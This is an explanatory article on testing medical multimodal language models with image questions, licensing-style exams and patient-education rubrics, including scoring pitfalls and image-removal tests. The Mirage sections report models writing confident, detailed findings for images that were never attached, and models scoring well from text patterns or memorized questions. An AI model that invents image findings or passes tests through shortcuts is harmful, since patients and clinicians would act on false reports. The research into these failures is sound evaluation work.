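# How medical multimodal language models are tested with image questions, knowledge examinations and patient-education tasks

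## What are these models asked to do, and why are the tasks tested separately?

Medical multimodal language models take medical images together with text and answer in text. The image may be a chest X-ray, a slice of a CT scan, a microscope slide or a phone picture of a rash. The text may be a question, a few lines of history or a whole radiology report. Answers range from one word to a page of advice. Researchers also call these systems vision-language models or multimodal large language models. The term "medical multimodal model" covers both general-purpose chatbots that accept pictures, such as the GPT, Gemini and Claude models, and models trained further on medical material.

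Most conversational models share a design that *Multimodal AI in Healthcare* (Razzaq, Taj and Iqbal, 2026) describes as an encoder, a connector and a decoder. The image encoder divides the picture into patches and turns each patch into a list of numbers. The connector, often a small layer, converts those numbers into the form in which the language model represents words. The language model, which is the decoder, processes the converted patches and the words of the question as one sequence and writes its answer piece by piece. This matters for testing because the language model learned much of its medicine from text and can produce a fluent medical answer even when the connector passes on little useful information.

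Few teams build such a model from scratch. LLaVA-Med, an early and much-copied medical model, began as a general-purpose model called LLaVA. Its developers first trained only the connector, then trained the connector and the language model together on dialogues generated by GPT-4. The training took under 15 hours on one machine with eight graphics processors. Google's MedGemma likewise starts from the general-purpose Gemma 3, and the *MedGemma Technical Report* (2025) justifies the extra medical training on the grounds that generic models can lack a nuanced understanding of medicine. It is less clear how much the extra training helps. *How Far Have Medical Vision-Language Models Come?* (2025) compared general-purpose and medical models and found that the medical ones often matched or beat larger general-purpose ones, but that no model led on every test.

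Clinicians, students and patients all have uses for these systems. *Clinical artificial intelligence applications of vision-language foundation models* (Thirunavukarasu, Li and colleagues, 2026) lists drafting radiology reports, sorting scans by urgency and answering students' questions about annotated images, but notes that these uses are not yet common in routine care. Pain News Network's *Patients Are Becoming Less Open to AI in Healthcare* cites an American Medical Association survey in which 81% of physicians used AI, but for following research and keeping records, which don't require reading images.

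Patients are well ahead of hospitals in using these models. *From Diagnoses to Treatments, Why Americans Use AI Chatbots for Health* (Kikuchi, Pasquini and Yam, 2026) reports a June 2026 survey of 3,488 US adults. A quarter said they use chatbots to work out what is causing symptoms, 20% to understand laboratory results and 15% to help decide whether to see a doctor. KFF's *1 in 3 Adults Are Turning to AI Chatbots for Health Information* (2026) found that 13% of adults have uploaded personal medical information such as test results or doctors' notes. Scientific American's *A third of Americans say they’ve asked AI* describes one such patient, a 77-year-old in Wisconsin who had Claude explain her imaging results before she saw her doctor for a follow-up appointment. In the KFF poll, however, 42% of those who had asked a chatbot about their physical health never followed up with a professional.

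Neither survey counted photographs, but patients do send them when they can. *MedRealMM* (2026), a test set drawn from Chinese online medical consultations, contains 5,620 cases, each with one to ten images uploaded by the patient. In patient-facing use, the patient reads or acts on the output before any clinician has checked it, so this use has the least protection against a wrong answer.

### One mole, three test items

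In an invented case, a 52-year-old woman photographs a mole on her calf. The photo shows a flat, evenly oval brown mark with a nearly black patch on one side. She types that it has grown since the spring and started to itch, and asks whether it can wait until she returns from a month abroad.

An evaluator could turn the photograph into a visual question answering (VQA) item. In VQA, a model gets an image and a question about it, and the evaluator compares its answer with a reference answer. Structured VQA fixes the question types and answer formats in advance. Here the question might be what colour the mole is compared with the skin around it, with "red", "brown", "black" and "a combination" among the options. The right answer is "a combination", and a model that chose "brown" would miss the feature that matters most in this picture. In *DermaVQA-DAS*, Yim, Ben Abacha and colleagues (2025)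 wrote questions of this kind about the colour, size, texture and number of lesions in patients' own skin photographs. Three medical annotators answered every question, their majority vote became the reference answer, and a program marked the models' answers.

The same mole can also appear in a knowledge examination, which is a set of questions taken from, or modelled on, licensing or specialist examinations, with or without images. The question would describe a 52-year-old woman with a growing, itching, unevenly coloured mole and offer five next steps: reassurance, a steroid cream, freezing, a review in three months, or urgent referral. Urgent referral is correct according to *Suspected cancer*, the referral guideline of England's National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE), which includes a seven-point checklist for pigmented skin lesions. Change in size, irregular shape and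 irregular colour score two points each. A diameter of 7 mm or more, inflammation, oozing and a change in sensation score one each. The guideline recommends referral on the suspected-cancer pathway for a suspicious lesion that scores three or more. This mole scores five, with two points for growth, two for colour and one for the itch. A program compares the model's chosen letter with the answer key, and a model that guessed at random would be right 20% of the time.

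The item also has a weakness. A model could correctly choose urgent referral without processing the photograph, because the growth and itching the woman describes already score three in total.

Her own message serves as the third item, a patient-education task, in which the model explains a finding, condition or treatment to a lay person, in one answer or over a conversation. More than one wording can be correct. A good reply might be: "Your mole has two shades, brown and nearly black, and you say it has grown and itches. A photo can't show whether this is skin cancer, but a doctor should look at changes like these soon. Please ring your GP this week, before you travel, and say that a mole has changed." Cancer Research UK already puts the checklist in plain words, describing irregular colour as patchy colouring or different shades of brown, black or pink.

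A clinician or a model judge (a second language model that scores the text) can mark that reply using a rubric, a written list of criteria with points. In *IMCBench*, Xenochristou, Joshi and colleagues (2026) used two model judges to score conversations about skin photographs. They first adjusted the rubric until the judges' safety scores agreed with clinicians' about as well as clinicians agreed with each other. The judges give one to five points each for safety, accuracy and the handling of uncertainty. The safety score depends mainly on whether the patient gets a firm referral when the condition warrants one. A reply loses points for a vague timeframe and for backing down when the patient objects. So "you might want to get that looked at sometime" would score worse than the reply above. The colour and referral questions can't measure that difference.

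Evaluators want different things from an explanation, however. *Rethinking Patient Education as Multi-turn Multi-modal Interaction* (Yao, Tang and colleagues, 2026) introduces a radiology test in which the model has to explain what a report and its images show and decline questions about medical decisions. The woman's question about her travel plans would probably be out of scope in that test, but it is central under the Xenochristou rubric. High scores on two "patient education" tests may therefore reflect opposite behaviour.

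### Why evaluators split the work

The woman asks for all of this in a single request, but evaluators test the parts separately, partly to save grading time. Once the reference answers exist, a program can mark thousands of multiple-choice answers consistently in seconds. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 445 benchmarks, the standard test sets researchers use to compare language models, and found that 81.3% scored answers at least partly by exact match with a reference, while 17.1% used a model judge and 13.0% used human ratings. Specialists' time is scarce. In *Are Multimodal LLMs Ready for Clinical Dermatology?* (Jiang, Kim and colleagues, 2026), dermatologists graded the reasoning in answers from only some of the models studied because of the effort involved.

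Scoring by rule can penalize a correct answer for its wording. A model that correctly writes "brown with a black patch" may get no credit if the program checks for the words "a combination". Bean and colleagues found that 21.1% of the benchmarks they examined require a particular output format, and they advise testing formatting skill separately so that it does not distort the score.

Some tasks are also attractive to test because their answers already exist. Examination boards have written the questions and checked the answer keys. Alaa, Hartvigsen and colleagues (2025), in *Medical Large Language Model Benchmarks Should Prioritize Construct Validity*, looked at the 100 most cited papers on medical language models from the previous five years and found that 60% evaluated their models on public benchmarks built from medical examinations. For images, a radiologist's report or a biopsy result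 can supply the reference answer; every skin photograph in IMCBench has a biopsy-proven diagnosis. Tasks that ask for an explanation to a patient rarely come with an answer key, so *MedRealMM* had to involve physicians in writing between 3 and 19 criteria for every case.

The best scientific argument for testing the tasks separately is that it can show where a model fails. If the woman gets bad advice, the model may have missed the black patch, failed to recall the referral rule, or recalled it but softened it into a suggestion. A single overall score cannot distinguish these failures. Bean and colleagues recommend measuring the components of a complex ability separately for this reason, and the results of Yim and colleagues illustrate the benefit. The April 2025 version of OpenAI's o3 averaged 79.8% on their skin questions. It scored 98% on whether the skin itched, which patients often mention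 in their message, and 60% on the colour of the lesion, where the photograph is the main evidence. Some of that gap may be due to the number of answer options, which was twelve for colour and three for itch. Even so, the separate scores suggest to a developer that the model may have trouble with images, which the average alone would not reveal.

The tasks are also tested separately partly because the tests came from different areas of research. Lau, Gayen and colleagues (2018), in *A dataset of clinically generated visual questions and answers about radiology images*, introduced VQA-RAD, the first manually built collection in which clinicians asked questions about radiology images and supplied the answers. It has 315 images and 3,515 question-answer pairs, according to *Vision-language models for medical report generation and visual question answering*, and most of its closed questions have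 yes/no answers. That format suited the systems in use until about 2023, which mostly picked from a fixed list of answers, according to Noshin, Dutta and colleagues (2026) in *Medical visual question answering with multimodal*. Examination testing came from work on text. MedQA, a set of multiple-choice questions from the United States Medical Licensing Examination, appeared in 2021 and became the most frequently used benchmark among the papers that Alaa and colleagues surveyed. Later, researchers began to give the same model several tests and report the scores side by side, which is known as a task battery. Work on patient conversations that include images came last, mostly in the past two years.

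### What a mark would have to mean

Whether any of these scores deserves trust depends on construct validity, the degree to which a test measures the ability it is said to measure. Lee Cronbach and Paul Meehl introduced the idea in psychology in 1955. Psychologists can't measure depression directly, as a thermometer measures temperature, so they infer it from answers to a questionnaire. Alaa and colleagues point out that a questionnaire weighted towards sleep and appetite might predict later illness quite well and still measure depression poorly, because it neglects low mood. A model's ability to read a skin photograph or explain safely must also be inferred from its answers. The colour question is a valid measure of image reading only if models score higher on it because they extract more from the picture, rather than because they habitually answer "brown".

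A licensing examination that is valid for people may not be valid for language models. These examinations establish that a future doctor has the minimum knowledge for practice, and their designers have refined them over decades by observing people. Alaa and colleagues see no compelling reason to assume that a pass means the same for a language model. To check, they matched each MedQA question to ten hospital notes in which a doctor's decision had turned on the same drug or diagnosis. GPT-4 answered 71% of the examination questions correctly but only 28% of the real cases. On cases matched to questions it had answered correctly, it scored 29%, so a correct examination answer predicted almost nothing about its performance on real cases. The size of the gap is uncertain because GPT-4 often gave no answer on the hospital notes, and a shared drug or diagnosis is a rough way to match questions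 to cases. GPT-4 was already an old model at the time, but the same method of checking a benchmark against patient records can be used for newer models.

A model may score well on the colour question, the referral question and the explanation without being safe for the woman with the mole to rely on. Those scores are evidence that she can safely rely on it only if the colour score depends on the picture, and so falls when researchers remove it, and if her photograph, taken at home in poor light, is enough like the test photographs. Jiang and colleagues give reason for doubt. GPT-4.1, a 2025 model, included the right diagnosis in its top three for 32% to 49% of cases in public collections, but for only 25% of real hospital consultations when it had the images alone. The hospital cases were also more often severe, which may explain some of the difference.

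The abilities would also have to work together. A model that can name both colours and knows the referral rule must apply both abilities when a worried person asks about something else, such as her travel dates. Xenochristou and colleagues found that safety scores dropped by 0.27 points on the five-point scale when the lesion was malignant, while accuracy scores held steady, so a good description of a dangerous mole did not ensure equally safe advice. The tests would have to cover whatever else the situation demands, such as asking whether the mole has bled or saying that the photograph is too blurred to judge. The woman would then have to understand the reply and ring her doctor before she leaves, and scoring the model's text cannot show whether she does.

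## How does structured visual question answering work?

A test that can rank models needs thousands of image questions, each with an answer that a program can check. Most developers start from images that clinicians have already labelled for another purpose. For *EyeVQA*, published in September 2026, Shao, Xie and colleagues built 20,000 question-answer pairs from 21 existing collections of retinal photographs, which show the back of the eye. They used fixed rules to turn the collections' diagnoses, severity grades, lesion outlines and landmark positions into questions and answers.

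### Building the test

The difficulty of a test depends a lot on which images are chosen. *MMBU* (D'Cunha, Lozano and colleagues, 2026) gathered 410 datasets that range from X-rays to electron microscopy. It accepted only labels made by people, left out datasets that developers often use to train medical models, and required sharp images with a clearly visible subject. The last rule makes the questions fair but excludes the blurred pictures a patient might send. For *PathOPEN* (Naeem, Xu and colleagues, 2026), two pathologists spent three months picking 157 cases with findings that would challenge a trainee, so its scores measure performance on hard microscope images.

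A program can easily convert specialists' labels into questions. If a specialist graded an eye as having severe diabetic retinopathy (damage to the retina caused by diabetes), the program can write a four-option question about the grade. If a specialist outlined a lesion, the program can write a question whose answer is a box around the lesion, and compute the correct box from the outline. No language model writes the answers in EyeVQA, so the answers can't include a model's inventions, but any mistakes in the original labels carry over.

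Radiology reports take more work to turn into questions because they are free text. *UCSF-PDGM-VQA* (Ghosh, Lateef and colleagues, 2026) used GPT-4o to read the reports on brain tumour scans and write up to 20 four-option questions for each. GPT-5.2 then checked whether the image and report were enough to answer each question, and a keyword filter removed questions that depended on the patient's history or on earlier scans. This left 2,387 questions about 473 scans. *Automated Report-Derived Oncology VQA Benchmark for Evaluating Vision-Language Models* (Liu, Gu and colleagues, 2026) restricted the language model more in half of its method. Clinicians first approved a form listing features visible on a scan, the model filled in the form from each report, and every completed field became a question.

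Wrong options need to be written as carefully as right ones. EyeVQA takes them from related diseases, neighbouring severity grades or similar-looking cases, so that a model can't discard them at a glance. *MedBookVQA* (Yip, He and colleagues, 2025), which made its questions from textbook figures, instructed a language model to write wrong options that matched the correct answer in length and structure. The model was also told to avoid broader categories and neighbouring organs, which might also be correct. Experts struggle to write good wrong options too. PathOPEN's pathologists meant theirs to differ subtly from the right answer, but when five other pathologists rated them, 61% of the ratings placed them far from it.

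The order of the options alone can spoil a test. Ghosh and colleagues found that GPT-4o had put the correct answer first in 84.7% of their questions. A program that always chose the first option would have beaten every model they tested. When they shuffled the options, MedGemma 1.5's accuracy fell from 63.6% to 51.2%. They now distribute the shuffled version by default. In EyeVQA's single-choice questions, the correct answers are spread almost evenly, with each of the four letters correct between 24% and 27% of the time.

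Clinicians usually check only a sample of the questions. A neuroradiology fellow reviewed 75 of the brain tumour questions, found one unanswerable and judged 86.7% clinically relevant. If that sample is typical, about 300 questions in the full set have little clinical relevance. D'Cunha and colleagues used their experts' time more efficiently by writing one question template per dataset, so three experts could review them all. EyeVQA relies mainly on the clinicians who labelled the source images, and its rules exclude doubtful cases, such as ranking questions in which two eyes are equally diseased.

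Finally, developers decide which answers to publish. If a model has been trained on public answers, a high score may reflect memory. D'Cunha and colleagues released 3,162 of their hardest open questions with answers and kept 9,303 for their own use. All nine models they tested on both sets scored lower on the hidden questions. Claude Opus 5.5, for example, scored 37.0% on the public questions and 33.6% on the hidden ones. D'Cunha and colleagues caution against drawing strong conclusions from the gap, because the two sets draw on partly different sources. Shao and colleagues publish all their question-answer pairs, which makes their results easy to reproduce but also allows future models to be trained on the answers.

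### Question types and scores

EyeVQA's seven formats cover four kinds of task. In recognition questions, the model picks the disease, grade or finding that fits the photograph. In verification questions, it judges whether a statement about the photograph is true. Comparison questions involve several photographs, such as ranking four eyes by severity. Location questions require a point or a box on the image. Of all questions, 44.5% need more than one image. The guessing scores in this table are calculated from the scoring rules, and the best scores come from the 14 models that Shao and colleagues tested.

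| Format | What the model returns | Scoring rule | Score from random guessing | Best score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single choice | One of four letters | 100 if correct, otherwise 0 | 25 | 60.2 |
| True or false | One word | 100 if correct, otherwise 0 | 50 | 76.2 |
| Multi-select | Several letters | Letters shared with the reference, divided by all letters in either answer | Varies | 63.3 |
| Variable-select | One or more letters, number not given | Same as multi-select | Varies | 51.6 |
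| Ranking | Four images in order | Share of the six pairs in the right order | 50 | 60.0 |
| Point location | One point | 100 if close enough to the target, otherwise 0 | Under 1 | 70.7 |
| Bounding box | One rectangle | Shared area divided by combined area | Varies | 58.1 |

For single-choice and true-or-false questions, accuracy is the share of answers that exactly match the reference. The select formats give partial credit. If the right answers are A and C and the model returns A, C and D, two of the three letters appear in both sets, so the model scores 67.

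For boxes, the program divides the area the two rectangles share by the total area they cover, a measure called intersection over union. If a drawn box is the right size but sits half its width too far to the left, it shares half its area with the correct box, and the two together cover one and a half times the area of one box. The score is therefore 0.5 divided by 1.5, or 33%. This box would receive a third of the credit in EyeVQA but none in MMBU, where D'Cunha and colleagues count a box as correct only if its score reaches 50%.

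### Correcting for chance

Scores from different formats are hard to compare because guessing pays better in some of them. The usual correction subtracts the chance level and rescales the rest:

corrected score = (accuracy − chance) / (1 − chance)

A corrected score of 0 means the model did no better than guessing, and 1 means it got everything right. Suppose a model is right 70% of the time. On yes/no questions, where chance is 50%, its corrected score is (0.70 − 0.50) / 0.50 = 0.40. On five-option questions, where chance is 20%, it is (0.70 − 0.20) / 0.80 = 0.63.

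The correction can reverse a result. Naeem and colleagues tested six small open models with yes/no and five-option questions about the same microscope images. The models averaged 62.7% on the yes/no questions and 42.4% on the five-option ones, so the yes/no questions look much easier. After correction, the averages are 0.25 and 0.28, so the models did slightly better on the five-option questions.

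Correcting for guessing also changes how EyeVQA's results look. The best single-choice and ranking scores are both about 60, but after correction they are 0.47 and 0.20. Shao and colleagues credit the top model in ranking, Intern-S1-Pro, with strong ordering ability, but a score of 60 means it ordered 3.6 of every six pairs correctly, when shuffling the photographs at random would give three. The highest overall score, 62.8 for Intern-S2-Preview-397B, combines formats with very different guessing levels, so it can't be read as the share of questions the model understood.

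When questions have different numbers of options, chance accuracy is the average of one divided by the number of options for each question. Liu and colleagues used this calculation and found that GPT-5 scored slightly below chance on one set of liver MRI questions, at 25.9% against 28.9%. Chance correction assumes that a model without knowledge guesses evenly among the options. But a model with no knowledge would earn a corrected score of 0.80 on the unshuffled brain tumour questions by always choosing the first option. Chance correction is therefore informative only if the developers have also balanced the answers.

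### Scoring answers in the model's own words

Open questions have no answer options, so a model gains little by guessing. The scoring program then needs another way to compare the model's answer with the reference answer. The simplest method is to count the words they share. One common version, token F1, divides twice the number of shared words by the total number of words in both answers.

Suppose the reference answer for a retinal photograph is "The image shows no bleeding near the centre of the retina", which has 11 words. One model answers, "The image shows bleeding near the centre of the retina." All ten of its words appear in the reference, so it scores 20/21, or 0.95, although it reports bleeding that isn't there. Another model answers, "The macula is free of haemorrhage." The macula is the central part of the retina, so this answer is correct, but it shares only "the" and "of" with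 the reference and scores 4/17, or 0.24. The formula gives "no" the same weight as "the", even though removing "no" reverses the meaning of the reference.

Other word-overlap measures have similar problems. BLEU-1 is the share of the model's words that appear in the reference, with a penalty for short answers, and it would give the wrong sentence about 0.90. BLEU-4 also compares runs of up to four words. *WILSON* (2026), a study of text generated from pathology images, interprets low BLEU-4 scores on long diagnostic texts as a sign of different wording, not necessarily a wrong diagnosis. ROUGE-L is based on the longest series of words that both texts contain in the same order. *Toward Guarantees for Clinical Reasoning in Vision Language Models via Formal Verification* (2026) gives the example of two chest X-ray phrases, "blunted costophrenic angle" and "trace pleural effusion", which can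 both describe a little fluid around the lung but have no words in common.

Doctors' ratings confirm that the problem occurs in practice. In *MORQA*, Yim, Ben Abacha and colleagues (2025) asked two dermatologists to rate models' answers to patients' questions about skin photographs, then compared the ratings with automatic scores. A correlation of 1 would mean perfect agreement and 0 none. ROUGE-1, which counts shared single words, reached 0.06 and ROUGE-L 0.20. Gemini 1.5 Pro, used as a model judge, did better at 0.41, but that is still far too low for it to replace a dermatologist. D'Cunha and colleagues also use a model judge for open answers and instruct it to look specifically for errors in negation, left versus right, and severity.

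The question format can change which model looks best. In PathOPEN, the pathology model Patho-R1 ranked first of six on multiple-choice questions but fifth on open-ended ones, which Naeem and colleagues scored by word overlap. LLaVA-Med ranked fifth on multiple-choice questions and second on open-ended ones. Six models are too few to establish how closely the two rankings agree, but a hospital choosing between these two models would find that the better one depends on the format.

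### What recent tests find

To learn whether the high scores many models have published on older tests reflect good perception, D'Cunha and colleagues compared medical models with the general-purpose base models they were built from. Every medical model did better than its base model on three older tests, VQA-RAD, SLAKE and PathVQA. On the matching parts of MMBU, OctoMed kept its advantage, MedGemma showed almost none and the Lingshu models did worse than their base models. One possible reason is that the medical models had been trained on the older tests' training questions. The comparison can't prove that, because the tests differ in other ways too.

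Newer general-purpose models do better on MMBU but remain far from reliable. Claude Opus 5.5 had the highest average across eight tasks, at 45.3%, followed by GPT-6 Astra at 42.5%. Opus 5.5 classified 58.0% of images correctly when given options and 32.2% when it had to name the answer itself. The drop was larger for location, where it picked the correct box from a set of candidates 61.2% of the time but drew an acceptable box in only 24.3% of cases. The lower figures come from tasks that are closer to unaided reading, since a patient's photograph doesn't come with diagnoses or boxes to choose from.

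These figures also depend on how the researchers run the test. In an earlier comparison, Claude Opus 5 scored 0.203 at choosing the correct box, barely above the 0.172 of random guessing. It scored 0.488 after the researchers added step-by-step instructions and more background about each image. This increase is larger than most of the differences between models, but the researchers also changed the selection of questions and the scoring measure, so the size of the improvement is uncertain.

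EyeVQA shows more clearly that a model may name a disease correctly and still be unable to mark where it is. MedGemma-4B had the second-best true-or-false score, 71.1, but scored only 6.2 for marking locations with boxes. Qwen3-VL-8B, a general-purpose model, scored lower on true-or-false questions (60.1) but much higher on boxes (46.2). Training probably explains part of this, since a model with little training in writing coordinates will do badly on boxes even if it has processed the lesion well. Shao and colleagues tested only the lightweight versions of Google's Gemini 3.1 and 3.5, so EyeVQA doesn't show whether the largest commercial models have the same weakness.

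Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) avoid the coordinate problem in *Towards Clinically Interpretable Ophthalmic VQA via Spatially-Grounded Lesion Evidence* by asking for evidence in words. Their test, FundusGround, divides the retina into named regions around its centre. A complete answer to "Does this fundus image show signs of diabetic retinopathy?" might be "Yes", with "soft exudates" (pale patches on the retina) as the lesion and "outer superior" as the region. A program scores the answer, lesion type and region separately. GPT-4o, a 2024 model, correctly answered 40% of single-choice questions in a sample of 100, but scored 5 out of 100 for lesion types and below 1 for regions.

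Training models to give evidence as well as answers improved their results. After Wang and colleagues trained Qwen3-VL-8B to state the lesion before answering, it got 85.6% of single-choice questions right. It scored 42 for lesion type and 32 for region, so many of its correct answers still came with wrong or incomplete evidence, which an ordinary accuracy score would not show. Training MedGemma 1.5 to give the evidence raised its accuracy on questions with several correct options by 26 points over training on answers alone, which suggests that learning to give evidence also helps a model answer correctly.

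Most current models can't process a whole brain scan. A scan in the UCSF-PDGM-VQA collection has about 23 series of some 150 slices each, or nearly 3,500 images. Ghosh and colleagues had to reduce this to between one and 23 slices, sometimes combined into a single image. A separate program picked the slices with the most tumour, so the models didn't have to find it. Even with that help, MedGemma 1.5 scored between 61% and 73%, depending on how it received the slices, on the 75 questions that the neuroradiology fellow also answered. The fellow scored 88%. Some other models did about as well with a black image as with the scan.

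### What the format leaves out

A structured question includes some of what a doctor would otherwise have to work out. One of the brain tumour questions asks for "the locations of the two synchronous masses (presumed diffuse glioma)". This wording reveals that there are two masses and that they are probably diffuse glioma. Similarly, a question about the mole's colour indicates that colour matters, which the woman's own message doesn't. Structured VQA can't measure whether a model would check the colour unprompted, because the test developer has chosen the question.

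Most of these tests also do not let a model say that an image is unusable. Naeem and colleagues gave their human raters this choice, and the pathologists marked 17 of 50 yes/no items from the older PathVQA collection as impossible to judge, although how often they did so varied greatly between pathologists. The six models in the study had to answer all 50 items with "yes" or "no". Some developers do test for image quality. *DrVD-Bench* (2025) includes questions about noise and other defects in medical images, but a model that answers those correctly may still fail to mention a defect when the question is about a disease.

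Tests outside medicine show how developers could include unanswerable questions. *Dr. No* (2026), a study of when models decline to answer, uses two such tests. UNK-VQA adds "Unanswerable" to the options. MM-UPD pairs each ordinary question with one that can't be answered, either because no option is correct or because the question doesn't fit the image. A model earns full credit only if it answers the first correctly and declines the second, so it can't succeed by always answering or always refusing.

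The scores also don't reflect how confident a model is. A model that is almost certain of option B gets the same mark as one that barely prefers it to option C, because both answer "B". Guessing is rewarded as well. EyeVQA gives zero for a refusal, while a random answer earns on average 25 points on a single-choice question and 50 on a ranking question. Applying the chance correction to each question separately, as *MuseBench* (2026) does for questions about art and performance, would reduce that reward. With five options, a correct answer would score 1 and a wrong one −0.25, so guessing would average zero, the same as a refusal.

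How a question is asked can affect whether a model declines to answer. *How Medical VLMs Underutilize Their Vision Encoders* (2026) reports an experiment in which researchers covered the main skin lesion in 200 images and asked MedGemma-4B for a diagnosis. The model gave one in 88% of cases, usually basal cell carcinoma, a common skin cancer. When the researchers asked it to describe the image first, it declined to diagnose in 72% of cases. Under EyeVQA's rules, each of those refusals would have scored zero.

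## Do high scores on image questions show that the model used the image?

A high score doesn't by itself show that the model used the image, because models can often get the answer from the words of the question. The simplest check is the image-removal test, in which researchers ask the same questions with and without the images and compare the scores. If a question depends on its image, accuracy without the image should fall to chance.

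Some researchers remove the image by sending only the question, while others replace it with a blank picture. Ghosh and colleagues, for example, gave models a black image in place of a brain scan. Researchers also have to decide whether to tell the model that the image is missing, and that choice affects the score.

A model can score well without images when the questions don't require them. The examination question about the mole gives enough history to justify urgent referral, so a model that answers it correctly without the photograph has made no mistake. The question is a poor test of image reading, and the same model might still rely on the photograph when it has one. Removing images therefore tests the questions more than the model. To find out whether a model uses an image it is given, researchers need to change the image and see whether the answer changes.

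### Descriptions of images that nobody sent

In *Mirage*, Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2026) first tested how models respond when an image is missing. They prepared 200 questions about images, ten in each of 20 categories that included chest X-rays, skin lesions, paintings and handwriting, and sent them with no image attached. One question was "What type of fracture is visible in this chest X-ray?" GPT-5 then judged whether each reply mentioned the missing image or expressed any uncertainty. The mirage rate, which is the share of replies that did neither, averaged more than 60% across the models tested, which included GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5.

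The invented descriptions were detailed. GPT-5 wrote a radiology report on a chest X-ray that didn't exist, with separate findings and a conclusion that nothing was wrong. When asked to identify the tissue on a missing microscope slide, GPT-5 named kidney and Claude Sonnet 4.5 named heart muscle, and each listed microscopic features to support its answer.

The wording around the question had a large effect on mirage rates. When Asadi and colleagues told models to base their statements on the visual evidence, as evaluators often do, most models' rates rose to between 90% and 100%. The models acknowledged missing images more often in the companies' own chat apps than through the programming interfaces that researchers and app developers use. But adding "Number of attachments: 1" to the message largely removed this difference.

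The rate also depends on what counts as a mirage. The judge looked only for an admission or a sign of doubt, so it would also have counted a confident reply that described no image. Carnegie Mellon University reports a much lower figure. In nearly 11,700 responses to medical questions without images, Claude, GPT-5 and Gemini declined to answer about 82% of the time and invented a diagnosis in the other 18%. Outside medicine, *Seeing Is Solving*, a study of mathematics problems that come with figures, found that models overwhelmingly refused when the figure was missing. These models can evidently decline, so a single mirage rate can't describe how a model will behave in every app.

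### How much of the score remains

Asadi and colleagues next removed the images from six established tests. Three were medical: VQA-RAD, MicroVQA (microscope images) and MedXpertQA-MM, which has 2,000 five-option questions at specialist level. They summarized each result as a mirage score:

mirage score = accuracy without images / accuracy with images × 100%

Without images, GPT-5.1 answered 877 of the MedXpertQA-MM questions (43.9%) correctly. With images, it answered 65.5% correctly. Its mirage score, the share of its accuracy that it kept without images, is 43.9 / 65.5, or 67%. Across the six tests, the four models kept 70% to 80% of their accuracy on average. The averages for individual tests ranged from 60% to 99%, with the medical tests towards the upper end.

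Lucky guesses inflate these figures. If a model scores 70% on yes/no questions with images and guesses at random without them, its score will fall to about 50%. That gives a mirage score of 71%, even though its guesses don't depend on the text. All 430 VQA-RAD questions in *Mirage* are yes/no, so a high mirage score on that test is weak evidence of shortcuts. Subtracting the chance level from both accuracies before dividing removes this effect. The last column below applies that correction to the MedXpertQA-MM results.

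| Model | Accuracy without images | Accuracy with images | Mirage score | Mirage score corrected for guessing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 43.9% | 65.5% | 67% | 52% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 49.2% | 65.9% | 75% | 64% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 37.9% | 77.8% | 49% | 31% |

All three models still scored far above chance without images. Adding the images improved their scores, and Gemini 3 Pro gained the most. It scored 37.9% on MedXpertQA-MM without images and gained 39.9 points with them. On MicroVQA, it scored 32.1% without images and gained 36.7 points. These results, from Asadi and colleagues' own counts, contradict their statement that accuracy without images was larger than the gain from adding them in every pairing of model and test.

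Some of the accuracy without images comes from legitimate medical knowledge, since a case history can point to the diagnosis. Some may come from memorized questions. Adding the name of the test to the instructions raised Gemini 3 Pro's accuracy without images, which suggests that its training data included these questions or similar ones. The instructions in the main experiment also named the tests, so neutral instructions might have produced lower scores.

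Asadi and colleagues repeated three of the tests with GPT-5.1, this time telling it that the image had been removed and that it should take its best guess. Its accuracy fell on all three tests. On MMMU-Pro, a test of university-level subjects, accuracy fell in 23 of 30 subjects, rose in five and stayed the same in two.

They suggest that a model that behaves as if it has an image uses hidden patterns in the questions that it doesn't use when it is explicitly guessing. They acknowledge that this is an inference, because they didn't examine the model's internal workings. The added instruction also asked GPT-5.1 to write a reason for its answer, which may have contributed to the drop.

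The result matters to test developers whatever the cause. They usually find questions that don't need their image by asking a model to guess without it, and MicroVQA screened its questions this way. If models do worse when told to guess, this screening will miss some questions they can answer from the text alone.

### The text-only model that outscored radiologists

Asadi and colleagues then tested how well a model could do using only patterns in the text. They used ReXVQA, a collection of about 696,000 four-option questions on chest X-rays. They trained a small version of Qwen2.5, which has 3 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) and can't accept images, on 100,000 questions and answers from the public training set, without the images. On ReXVQA's hidden test questions, it did better than every leading multimodal model in the comparison and beat the radiologists by more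 than 10% on average. It also wrote explanations that described X-ray findings, and some of these explanations were indistinguishable from the reference ones.

Memorizing the test can't explain this result, because the hidden questions were not in the training set and Qwen2.5 came out about nine months before ReXVQA. But the training and test questions come from the same collection, so any habits in how its developers wrote the right and wrong options would appear in both. The small model could learn those habits from 100,000 examples, while the radiologists had no such training and had to rely on the X-rays. The comparison proves that a model can reach a top score on ReXVQA without reading any X-rays, but it doesn't show who reads them better.

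Asadi and colleagues trained the small model specifically to find these patterns, so its result doesn't prove that the leading models used them. The concern is greater for models that developers train further on medical question sets. These models may learn the habits of question writers, which could be one reason why the medical models that D'Cunha and colleagues tested mostly lost their advantage on MMBU.

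### Filtering out the questions that don't need an image

Asadi and colleagues propose a fix called B-Clean. Every model in a comparison first answers the whole test without images. The evaluators then delete each question that at least one model got right, and the models answer the remaining questions with images. The evaluators can also train a text-only model to find more questions to delete.

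Applying the filter to GPT-5.1, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 3 Pro cut MedXpertQA-MM from 2,000 questions to 514. GPT-5.1's accuracy with images fell from 65.5% on the full test to 41.1% on the remaining questions, and Gemini 3 Pro's fell from 77.8% to 52.3%. Gemini 3 Pro ranked first on all three tests before and after filtering. The other two models swapped places on two of the tests, but on MedXpertQA-MM they had been only 0.4 points apart before filtering.

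The filter deletes many questions by luck, as a calculation not in *Mirage* shows. Suppose three models know nothing and guess independently among five options. A question survives only if all three get it wrong, which happens 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 = 51.2% of the time, so the filter would delete about 49% of a sound test. B-Clean deleted 74.3% of MedXpertQA-MM. Luck can't explain all of that, but the figure doesn't show that three quarters of the questions can be answered from text.

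The overlap between the models' correct answers supports the same conclusion. If the models had all succeeded on the same questions, the filter would have deleted only the 49.2% that Gemini 2.5 Pro got right without images. If their successes had been unrelated, it would have deleted about 82%. The actual figure is closer to 82%, so the models often got different questions right. Obvious giveaways in the text would have led them to get more of the same questions right.

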